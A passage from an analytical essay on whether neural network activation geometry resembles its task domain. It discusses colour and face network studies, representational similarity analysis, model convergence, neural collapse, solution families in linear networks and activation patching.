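Townsend also compared the prototypes with the Munsell system, which is designed to describe colours as people judge them, because two networks could arrange their prototypes alike without matching how colours relate to each other. For hue, he spaced the categories equally around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple. For lightness and saturation, he used the differences between the Munsell numbers. The average distance correlations ranged from 0.89 for the five hues to 0.97 for the ten hues.

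With five hues the test is easy to pass. Five equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have only two distinct distances, 1.18 between neighbours and 1.90 between all other pairs. A correlation of 0.89 therefore shows little more than that neighbouring hues are usually closer together than other pairs. A network that spaced the five hues evenly around a ring in a random order would match perfectly one time in 12.

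The ten hues are a better test because they have 45 pairs and five distinct distances, and a random order around a ring would be correct only one time in 181,440. The match also can't come from the correct outputs, which make every pair of hues equally different.

The spectra might be responsible, however. For the ten hues, input and hidden prototypes correlate at 0.81, and hidden prototypes correlate with the hue circle at 0.97. When one list of numbers correlates with two others at a and b, the correlation between those two has to lie between

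a·b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a·b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The correlation between the input prototypes and the hue circle must therefore be between about 0.64 and 0.93. The average spectra already had much of the circular structure, and the hidden layer improved on it.

Calculating an average spectrum for each hue requires knowing which cards have that hue, which is what the networks had to learn. Before any averaging, the correlation between distances between inputs and distances between hidden-layer activations was only 0.20 for the ten-hue networks. The networks seem mainly to have brought together the scattered spectra of each hue, and the order of the hues may then have come largely from the light itself.

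Lightness is an even clearer case of inheritance. A lighter card reflects more light at most wavelengths, so the input patterns are already roughly ordered by lightness. The input and hidden patterns correlate at about 0.7 even without averaging.

The match also depends on which relations a researcher looks for. Townsend gave every card a position in the three-dimensional Munsell solid, which combines hue, lightness and saturation, and compared all the hidden patterns with it. Saturation networks matched the whole solid at 0.66 to 0.76 and hue networks at 0.62 to 0.66, but lightness networks, whose patterns resemble a scale of lightness, matched it at only about 0.15. O'Brien and Opie leave open which aspects of a domain a network should resemble, and the natural answer is the ones the task depends on.

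Opie and O'Brien supervised Townsend's thesis, so an independent replication would be valuable. It should include untrained networks, because a layer with random weights can also preserve some of the arrangement of its inputs, and Townsend's tables have no figures for such a layer.

### Face networks that share clusters and little else

Townsend's face networks show that the agreement found for colour isn't universal. He trained networks to identify the person in a photograph, using two sets of photographs. One set had 80 photographs, of ten people each showing eight expressions, and the other had 165, of 15 people each photographed in 11 conditions. He trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units on each set, and 105 networks with 5 to 25 hidden units.

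| Hidden units | Photographs | All patterns | Prototypes | Patterns within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 165 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 to 25 | 80 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 25 | 165 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks identified about 98% of withheld photographs in the first set and 95% in the second, but their prototypes had almost nothing in common as measured by distance correlation. Laakso and Cottrell's original comparison, which uses all the patterns, still gave scores of 0.83 and 0.74. Shared clusters can easily account for these scores. In the first set, if each person's photographs all produced the same pattern and the distances between different people's patterns varied at random by 15%, the correlation across all 3,160 pairs would be about 0.8.

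The smaller networks differed in their number of units, but so did the colour networks, whose prototypes agreed well. Townsend suggests that small layers may lack the capacity to encode relations that training doesn't require.

His appendix suggests a further explanation. Churchland's formula gives the same prototypes similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.93, so corresponding distances in different networks differed by only 12% to 14% on average. Since those distances were also uncorrelated, every person's prototype must have been at roughly the same distance from every other within each network, and distance correlation measured only the leftover variation. This is the regular shape that caused trouble for Churchland earlier, and it matches the labels, which treat all people as equally different.

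These networks pose a difficulty for O'Brien and Opie's theory because they recognise people well yet seem to encode nothing about which people look alike. A defender could say that naming people involves no relations among them except being different, so the arrangement matches the task perfectly. That would save the theory but remove most of its interest, since almost any network that separates its categories evenly would then match its task.

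The networks with 80 units have a consistent arrangement, but nobody knows what it resembles. Townsend picked the two people whose prototypes were closest and the two whose prototypes were farthest apart. He could not tell whether human judges would agree, and he did not collect any judgements. All the networks saw the same photographs, so lighting or hair shape could produce the same consistency.

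### The effect of the activation function

The arrangement of activation patterns seems to depend on the structure of both the labels and the inputs. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) separated these two influences in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* and found that the balance between them depends heavily on the activation function.

Their simplest task had four clusters of random inputs. The network had to output the label 0 for two clusters and 1 for the other two. A hidden layer could reflect the labels by bringing together clusters with the same label, or reflect the inputs by keeping all four apart. Either arrangement would let the output unit produce the correct labels.

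To measure the match, they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It is a close relative of distance correlation that works with dot products. A researcher subtracts the average pattern from every pattern, fills a table with the dot products between all pairs, and does the same for the labels or the inputs. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ KijLij / √(Σ Kij² · Σ Lij²)

In networks with tanh hidden units, the arrangement of the hidden patterns came to reflect the labels, while networks with ReLU units kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. A classifier fitted to the hidden patterns could recover groupings of the four clusters that the network had never learned. It became better at this as the ReLU networks trained and worse as the tanh networks trained.

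The reason lies in how backpropagation changes the weights w leading into a hidden unit:

change in w ∝ Σ εi · f′(w·xi) · xi

Here xi is an input, εi is the error on that input multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for inputs that switch the unit on and 0 for the rest, so a ReLU unit that initially responds to only one of the two clusters in a class learns only from that cluster and specialises in it further. Tanh flattens at both ends, so its slope is greatest where the unit's response is weak. A tanh unit therefore learns most from the cluster it responds to more weakly, and ends up responding to both clusters alike.

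Alleman and colleagues checked this by capping the ReLU at 1, so that it was flat at both ends. These networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though its size varied. But when the four clusters formed an exclusive-or problem, neither kind of network could reflect the labels in a single hidden layer, and adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

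All of Townsend's hidden units used tanh, which tends to make the arrangement of activations match that of the labels. This may be why the prototypes in his smaller face networks were so evenly spaced, since the labels were too. It also makes the hue circle more notable, because the hue labels contain no circle. ReLU networks might preserve the relations among hues even better, but they might also keep more irrelevant detail from the spectra.

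Replacing tanh with ReLU doesn't change the task domain. If it changes what the arrangement resembles, the resemblance can't depend on the domain alone, which is a problem for O'Brien and Opie. They could reply that the domain includes both inputs and correct answers, and that different networks resemble different parts of it. This reply fits their definition, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any hidden layer will resemble either the inputs or the correct answers.

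### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use nearly the same method to compare brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) because nobody knew which unit in a model corresponded to which cell or patch of tissue in a recording. A researcher shows the same stimuli to two systems, such as a person in a scanner and an image network. For each system, the researcher fills in a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. This difference is usually measured as 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. The score is the correlation between the two tables.

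The arrangement of activation patterns can carry enough information to identify what a person is looking at. Townsend describes a 2012 experiment in which Raizada and Connolly used brain scans of six people who had seen eight categories of stimulus. They removed the labels from one person's patterns, tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back, and chose the one whose dissimilarity matrix best matched the average of the other people's. Across the six people, this recovered 44 of the 48 labels. The relations among patterns must therefore have been distinctive for each category and similar from brain to brain.

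A high score is much weaker evidence that two systems work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), using two artificial systems whose workings they knew exactly. Each stimulus was a point on a plane. One system treated two stimuli as similar if their points were close together, and the other if their points lay in the same direction from the origin.

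The points (3,1) and (1,3) are 2.83 apart and their directions differ by 53 degrees, so both systems distinguish them. The points (1,1) and (3,3) are also 2.83 apart, but they lie in the same direction. The first system distinguishes them just as easily, while the second treats them as identical. A researcher who used only stimuli like the first pair would conclude that the systems were alike.

Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. In their simulation, the two systems' matrices correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles, where closeness and direction were related, and weakly for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where they were not. They call this dependence of the score on the stimuli a modulation effect. They found the same problems with real brain recordings, and argue that the nested categories in popular image collections make misleading scores likely.

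Some evidence suggests that the mimic effect didn't produce Townsend's colour results. If the cards alone had produced the agreement, the hue networks would also have agreed with the lightness networks, and they hardly did. The modulation effect is harder to rule out, because the Munsell cards sample colour at regular steps of hue, lightness and saturation, and a collection of leaves, rocks and fabrics might give different scores.

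Newer work recommends looking at more than one kind of relation. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair can't capture the shape of a set of patterns. Suppose, for example, that a network puts ten hues on an arc of a circle, with the gap between the last and the first three times as wide as the others. The distance correlation with a complete, evenly spaced hue circle is still about 0.9, although one could reasonably say that the network failed to connect purple with red.

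Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching, such as whether it forms a closed loop. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) had already proposed a version of representational similarity analysis that combines such features with distances. Adding a test for a closed loop to Townsend's correlations would help assess the claim that a network resembles hue.

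### Whether large models converge

The networks discussed so far are tiny, and each group learned from the same examples. If large models with different designs and training data ended up with the same arrangement, that would suggest the arrangement came from the world their data describes. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested it by measuring whether different models place similar inputs close together, and suggested that models move towards a shared arrangement as they grow and improve. The hypothesis also covers models trained on different kinds of data, so a model trained on photographs should arrange them in the same way that a model trained on text arranges their captions.

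*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) examined how much of this similarity could arise by chance. Researchers can measure this by shuffling the inputs, so that one model's pattern for a photograph of a dog is paired with the other model's pattern for an unrelated caption. Any similarity that remains can't come from shared content. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger models score higher partly because of this sort of similarity. After correcting for it, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of the whole arrangement.

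The rise remained for measures that consider only each input's nearest neighbours. The simplest of these finds the inputs closest to a given input in each of two models, for example the ten closest, and counts how many appear on both lists. As models got larger, their lists of neighbours overlapped more, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar.

This leaves a weaker resemblance than the one Townsend found for colour. O'Brien and Opie's definition allows it, because being a nearest neighbour is also a relation. But Churchland's solids, whose edges have definite lengths, would not carry over from one large model to another.

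Some of the similarity between language models also seems to have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training. Models with random weights scored higher, at 0.864, so training had made the models less alike overall. One plausible reason is that untrained models of similar design pass on the arrangement of their inputs in similar ways, while each trained model rearranges it in its own way. Training could still add shared structure if it replaces a trivial similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one. A raw score of 0.6 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for untrained models.

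A model's design can also affect how its activations are arranged after training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) studied four models. The three that read text only from left to right were more similar to one another by CKA than to the fourth, which reads in both directions, but a nearest-neighbour measure showed no such division. Three of the four models grouped words for related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. Related words often occur in the same passages, whereas writers tend to use one synonym in place of another, so the models may have learned more about which words occur together than about what they mean. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the finding suggests that models can share an arrangement because they learn the same patterns of word use from written language.

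*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging on, and that the test inputs also affect the scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes giving up the search for one correct measure. Inputs may have the same neighbours in two models but different distances between them, so researchers should report every test that a pair of models passes.

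*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between models, however close, would not establish what their patterns represent, because the same structure can match many different things. It suggests studying how models use that structure in particular tasks. The colour networks can be compared with the Munsell system, an outside standard, but nobody has a comparable chart of the domain for a model trained on most of the internet.

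## Can a network do the same task with a different arrangement?

The match Townsend found between hidden patterns and the hue circle may help colour networks name colours, or it may be a side effect of learning to name them. One way to find out is to change how a network's hidden patterns are arranged while keeping its task the same. If the network still gives the right answers, it did not need the match to produce them, as defenders of separable regions would expect. If the answers get worse, performance depends on something besides separable regions.

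### Stretching the hidden layer

Suppose a hidden layer of two units produces the patterns (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and two output units simply copy the two hidden values. Now multiply every hidden pattern h by a matrix M, and multiply the table of output weights, V, by the inverse of M, which is the matrix that undoes it:

(V·M⁻¹)·(M·h) = V·h

The outputs are the same for every possible pattern. Rotating the layer is one example, but rotation preserves all the distances, so it counts only against the view that single units carry the explanation. Other matrices can change the distances greatly, such as an M that stretches the first axis tenfold and reduces the weight on the first unit from 1 to 0.1.

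| Pair of original patterns | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1.41 | 10.05 |

Like any positive rescaling of a unit, this change also works in networks with ReLUs.

The same stretch would distort a perfect hue circle. If ten hues are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with red on the first axis, stretching that axis tenfold leaves some neighbouring hues 6.18 apart and two hues that were four steps apart only 1.90 apart. The distance correlation with the original circle drops from 1 to about 0.6, but with adjusted output weights the network would still name every hue as before.

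Multiplying by a matrix preserves some relations. Straight lines stay straight, midpoints stay midpoints, and the hues keep their order around what is now an ellipse. Structuralists, who share O'Brien and Opie's view, could say that these are the relations that matter, but this reply is weaker for wide layers. When a layer has at least as many units as patterns, it is possible that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, some M can move the patterns to any other positions that meet the same condition.

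Structuralists could also measure the distance between two patterns h and h′ after applying the output weights, as ‖V·h − V·h′‖. No choice of M changes this distance. But it is the distance between the two outputs, so calling two patterns similar would only mean that the network gives similar outputs for them.

### Two solutions to exclusive-or

Nonlinear networks can differ in ways that no matrix can undo. For example, exclusive-or has another solution besides the network described earlier, also with two ReLU units:

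h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

| Input | Pattern in the earlier network | Pattern in the new network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (2,1) | (0,0) | 0 |

The earlier network keeps (0,0) and (1,1) farther apart than any other pair, while the new one maps them to the same point. The correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances is about −0.89, although they give the same answer to every input. The earlier arrangement follows the number of active inputs, and the new one reflects whether the inputs differ and, if they do, which of them is active, but neither is better suited to the task.

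### Every solution of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a simple network has. It has one hidden layer and no activation functions:

h = W1·x

output = W2·h

This network can't solve exclusive-or, but it is simple enough that we can describe all the pairs of weight tables, W1 and W2, that give the lowest possible error on the training data. The description holds regardless of how the weights were set, and requires only that the hidden layer be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

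Multiplying by M produces some of the solutions, but not all of them. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the right answer, as long as the outgoing weights ignore them or cancel them out. Braun and colleagues distinguish four overlapping families of solutions by what each keeps as small as possible. Below, X is the table of all training inputs, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table A.

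| Family | What it minimises, besides training error | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W2·W1‖², the size of the overall map from input to output | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W1·X‖² + ‖W2‖², hidden activity plus outgoing weights | One for each training set |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖², all the weights | One for each training set |

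Braun and colleagues call an arrangement task-specific if the training data alone determine it, and task-agnostic if it depends on which solution the network uses.

In their main example, a network learns where 16 items belong in a tree of categories. Each item's input is a random list of numbers, so the inputs carry no information about which items are similar. The 31 outputs give the item's place in the tree. For a pea, the outputs for "alive", "plant" and "vegetable" should be 1, and the outputs for "animal" and "bird" should be 0.

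Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the table of hidden activations, with one row per unit and one column per item, forms a picture of an elephant. The network still assigns every item to its correct place, but the similarities among its activation patterns come from the picture rather than the tree. In a minimum-representation-norm solution, the activations look like noise, yet items that are close in the tree have similar patterns. In a minimum-weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect both the tree and chance similarities among the random inputs.

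The elephant example is a counterexample to the claim that a network needs a resemblance to its domain to do its task. But it relies on a hidden layer with as many units as items. The theorem doesn't apply to the colour network, because that network has fewer hidden units than outputs.

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit for every training image had to stay the same, but the exact outputs could change.

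They also altered the similarities among patterns without changing the outputs at all. One method was to add hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. Structuralists can fairly discount this, because activity that doesn't affect any later unit arguably shouldn't count towards a resemblance. That reason doesn't apply to rescaling a unit, because its activity still affects the output units.

This freedom affects how we interpret comparisons between networks. When Braun and colleagues moved pairs of linear networks randomly among their solutions, the correlation between task-agnostic networks rose and fell unpredictably, even when both computed the same function, but the correlation between task-specific networks of the same family stayed constant. The high correlations among Townsend's colour networks therefore suggest that training led them to a restricted set of solutions.

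### Noise in the weights

If so many arrangements work, there should be a reason separately trained networks often end up with similar ones. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that only task-specific arrangements have.

Task-specific arrangements don't cope better with noisy inputs than other arrangements do. The expected error from random input noise grows with ‖W2·W1‖², and M cancels out of that product. They aren't more accurate on new data either. Two networks with the same overall map give the same answers to new inputs, whatever their hidden layers look like. Braun and colleagues also proved that the best solutions for a second data set include task-agnostic ones.

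Noise in the weights has a different effect. If P is the number of training inputs and the noise is suitably scaled, the expected error is

(‖W1·X‖² + ‖W2‖² + constant) / 2P

Hidden activity appears in the formula because it multiplies any error in the outgoing weights. The outgoing weights appear because they multiply any error in the hidden activity, including errors from noise in the incoming weights. In the stretching example, the squares of the hidden activities add up to 2 and so do the squares of the outgoing weights, for a total of 4. After the stretch, the two sums are 101 and 1.01, or about 102 in total. The stretched network gives the same answers as long as its weights are exact, but the total is about 25 times as large.

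Only minimum-representation-norm solutions make this error as small as possible, and their arrangements are task-specific. Braun and colleagues found a similar result in simulations of ReLU networks. They took eight trained networks and rescaled units, added unread units or duplicated units, all without changing the outputs. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did the least harm, because noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes made the networks less accurate on new digits.

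This is the structuralist's best reply to the elephant, because here resemblance accompanies a real ability, that of giving the right answer even when the weights are imprecise. Brains need that ability because their synapses fluctuate in strength. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, may push artificial networks toward the same tolerance. The reply also explains why networks would develop similar arrangements even though the task permits almost any.

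This claim is weaker than the original one, however. Small activities and small weights protect the network, and the resemblance is a side effect of them. Braun and colleagues describe the preference for such solutions as an inductive bias (a tendency of the learning process), not a general principle.

The arrangement also resembles the correct answers more than the domain in any wider sense. When no training input is a weighted sum of the others, as with the 16 random inputs, the formula for the minimum-representation-norm arrangement reduces to

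S = √(Yᵀ·Y)

Here S is the table of dot products between hidden patterns, and Yᵀ·Y is the table of dot products between the correct outputs. The square root is a matrix root, so S multiplied by itself gives Yᵀ·Y. The pea's pattern is close to those of other vegetables because the labels group them together. If the labels for every pair of categories are equally different, the hidden patterns will be too.

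### Categories that become equally distant

Ordinary image classifiers come close to this if training goes on for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tested three network designs on seven collections of images. They kept training well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and observed four changes in the last hidden layer and its readout:

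- The patterns for each category shrank towards its prototype.
- The prototypes became equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another.
- The output weights for each category came to point in the same direction as its prototype.
- The network came to choose whichever category had the nearest prototype.

With C categories, the cosine of the angle between any two prototypes, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). Three prototypes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For the ten categories in CIFAR-10, every angle approaches about 96 degrees, so the cat prototype ends up as far from the dog prototype as from the truck prototype.

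A fully collapsed network can classify extremely well even though the distances between its categories carry no information about which categories are alike. Accuracy on new images generally improved during this phase, as did resistance to images subtly altered to cause errors. This fits Shea's view, which requires tight clusters but not any particular arrangement of them. Churchland's view relies on the distances between prototypes, which here don't reflect how alike the categories are, much as in Townsend's small face networks.

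Later work limits what we can conclude from neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as a gradual process that begins before training errors disappear. A network whose training stops earlier may therefore still place cats closer to dogs than to trucks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images or on other tasks. Papyan and colleagues also measured only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may keep more of the similarities between classes.

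### Learning something new from the same layer

If collapse discards useful structure, we would expect worse performance on other tasks. For example, if all dogs produce the same pattern, no later classifier can use that pattern to tell a poodle from a terrier. The arrangement can also matter when no information is lost. A network's own output weights can compensate for a stretched hidden layer, but a new classifier has to learn from a few examples which directions matter.

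Suppose a hidden layer represents photographs of animals and vehicles taken by day or at night, and its activation patterns for these four kinds of photograph form a square. A linear map M then shears the square by adding twice the second value of each pattern to the first.

| Photograph | Original pattern | Sheared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, day | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Vehicle, day | (1,0) | (1,0) |
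| Animal, night | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| Vehicle, night | (1,1) | (3,1) |

The network's own readout can classify all four patterns correctly in either arrangement, using h1 for the original patterns and h1 − 2·h2 for the sheared ones. If we train a new classifier to distinguish animals from vehicles using only the daytime photographs, with its boundary halfway between the two, that boundary is h1 = 0.5 for both arrangements. It also classifies the original night-time patterns correctly, but both sheared night-time patterns fall on the vehicle side.

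Bernardi, Benna and colleagues introduced a measure based on this kind of test, called cross-condition generalisation performance, in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). A researcher fits a linear classifier to patterns from some conditions, tests it on the remaining conditions, and averages the accuracy over different choices of held-out conditions. For separating animals from vehicles, the original square scores 100% and the sheared version scores 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on all four conditions could score 100% on either, so an ordinary test of separability would miss the difference.

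Ostojic and Fusi call a representation disentangled when it encodes two variables along perpendicular directions, as the square does. Such a layer supports generalisation while keeping both variables available. This favours the structuralists, because the square also resembles its domain. The step from animal to vehicle is the same by day and by night, and is perpendicular to the step from day to night.

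Learning from very few examples also depends on distances. Suppose a new classifier sees only one daytime animal, at (0,0), and one night-time vehicle, at (1,0.5), and assigns every later pattern to the nearer of the two. A night-time animal at (0,0.5) is 0.5 from the daytime animal and 1 from the vehicle, so the classifier labels it correctly. If M stretches the second axis tenfold, the night-time animal is 5 from the daytime animal and still 1 from the vehicle, so the classifier labels it a vehicle. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky found in *Neural representational geometry underlies concept learning* (2022) that the accuracy of this kind of learning depends on how far apart the categories' centres are and how widely each category spreads. These quantities are much like those that determine manifold capacity.

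In *Geometry of Shared Representations*, Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues (2019) adapted the approach of Bernardi and colleagues to study networks that had to do several tasks at once. The four tasks resembled naming the colour of a word, reading the word, pointing in a direction that depended on the colour, and pointing in a direction that depended on the word. If naming and pointing share one representation of colour, the average activation patterns for the four tasks form a parallelogram. Sharing should speed up learning but cause interference when a network has to name the colour and point according to the word at the same time.

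They trained ten variants of the network, some on one task at a time and others on several together. A measure based on the parallelogram had a correlation above 0.75 with multitasking errors in every variant, and identified which kind of training a network had received with over 95% accuracy. Estimates of how many dimensions the patterns occupied did equally well, but standard measures based on distances or correlations between patterns did not. The best arrangement therefore depends on what the network will have to do. But the evidence is correlational, and the networks that were better at multitasking had been trained on it.

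Neuroscientists are still pursuing the idea in brains. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons while people used a joystick to chase virtual prey. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, they linked the geometry of the neurons' activity to generalisation across position and gaze. As with artificial networks, recordings alone can't establish that later processing uses this geometry.

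### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs were nearly identical. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre of the image, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture of a skull, so the picture shows its output for every input in its task.

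One of the networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the site mutated the networks that drew them to produce new images. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network of the same design from random weights, using backpropagation, until it drew the same skull.

Each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could inspect the whole computation. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. This implies that the activations were arranged differently, because a pixel and its mirror image produce the same activation pattern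 in any layer whose units are all symmetric. The trained network gave the two pixels different patterns and matched their colours only at the output.

In the evolved network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled because changes to one feature disturb others. They considered whether rotating the hidden layers might reveal a tidier organisation, but using other axes and changing the weights in random directions gave the same impression.

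The evolved network's history may explain much of the contrast. Its ancestors' weights changed randomly many times, and they left descendants only if somebody liked the resulting images. This would favour networks that respond to altered weights in an orderly way, while the trained network only had to match one picture. If so, the skull example fits Braun and colleagues' finding that disturbances to the weights can favour one internal organisation over another even when both perform the task equally well.

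*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between observation and intervention, because two networks can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone changes them. Kumar and colleagues go further, arguing that fracture and entanglement may limit the generalisation, creativity and later learning of large models. Their evidence for this is thin. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly totalled pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Six trials on an old model can't establish that it used separate mechanisms for counting. Their detailed comparisons also involve only three images, each drawn by a tiny network that draws only that image.

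### Easy features and hard features

Even in a network that has learned its whole task, the arrangement may mostly reflect the easy part. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss networks they had trained to report two unrelated features of the same input. A weighted sum of the inputs could detect the easy feature, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard feature for only about 5%. If each feature is present in half of the inputs, changing the easy feature moves the average activity pattern about three times as far as changing the hard one.

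The difference can mislead anyone who compares arrangements. In one experiment, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

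Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias partly to networks usually learning easy features first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that arrange the inputs differently, as the two exclusive-or networks do. The researchers found similar biases in convolutional networks and in transformers, the design behind most language models.

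These results also limit the structuralist's reply about noise in the weights. In Braun and colleagues' linear theory, the arrangement that best resists such noise gives two unrelated outputs that vary equally the same share of the variance in hidden-layer activations. The theory does not strictly cover Lampinen and colleagues' nonlinear networks, but the shares in those networks were over 50% and about 5%, which suggests that ordinary training can stop well short of that arrangement.

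Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and decrypting the result gives the correct answer. The encryption is a mathematical homomorphism because it preserves the relations created by adding and multiplying. But it is designed to make the encrypted states look unrelated to the numbers they encode, so physical similarities among the states should give no information about those numbers. O'Brien and Opie require physical relations to carry the resemblance, but a system like this can compute without any such physical resemblance.

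It is also too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats, which would help explain why their arrangements often agree. They offer another explanation, that the easiest features dominate every system's activity whether or not they are the most important.

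## Do networks use the arrangement when they compute?

An arrangement can match its task and appear in many networks without affecting their outputs. To test whether later layers depend on it, researchers change an activation pattern partway through a computation and check whether the output changes as expected from the arrangement. They may replace the pattern with one recorded from a different input (patching) or move it a chosen distance in a chosen direction (steering).

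Suppose a language model answers "What day is two days after Monday?", and its hidden patterns for the seven days form a circle. Replacing the Monday pattern with the Tuesday pattern should change the answer from Wednesday to Thursday. But the answer would also change this way in a network that didn't use the circle, if its seven patterns were distinct and it had memorised the answers for all 49 combinations of a starting day and a number of days from one to seven. The swap therefore shows that the pattern identifies the day, but it doesn't show that the day's place on the circle matters.

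The views predict different results when a researcher sets the hidden layer to a pattern that no input would produce, or reorders the categories while keeping them distinct. If O'Brien and Opie are right, each step along the structure should shift the answer by a corresponding step. If the patterns only fall into separable regions, the answer should stay the same until the pattern crosses a boundary. If single units explain what the network does, a few units with identifiable functions should produce any effect.

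A gradual change in the output is weak evidence by itself that a network uses the arrangement, because language models convert scores into probabilities. Suppose Monday and Tuesday are the only possible answers, and Monday's score is 4 points higher than Tuesday's at one activation pattern and 4 points lower at another. Moving in a straight line from the first pattern to the second lowers the probability of Monday smoothly from 98% to 2%, even though there are only two regions, one for each answer, with nothing between them.

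### Adding days by rotation

Calendar arithmetic can be done by rotation around a circle. If the days are numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6) and day k is placed at an angle of 2πk/7, each day is about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Friday is day 4, so four days later is day 8, which becomes day 1, Tuesday, after subtracting a full week. On the circle, Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and adding four days means turning another 205.7 degrees. The total is 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle of Tuesday.

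A network doesn't have to store angles to do this. It can store the cosine and sine of each angle and use two identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a·cos b + cos a·sin b

The cosine of 205.7 degrees is −0.90 and the sine is −0.43. The first identity gives 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 and the second gives 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, which are the coordinates of Tuesday. An output unit for day c can then take the weighted sum

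score = cos(a + b)·cos c + sin(a + b)·sin c = cos(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The identities require multiplying one activity by another, which a weighted sum can't do. Units with a curved response can approximate the product, because x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and some network designs multiply activities directly. Unlike a memorised table, the method works for combinations that weren't in the training data.

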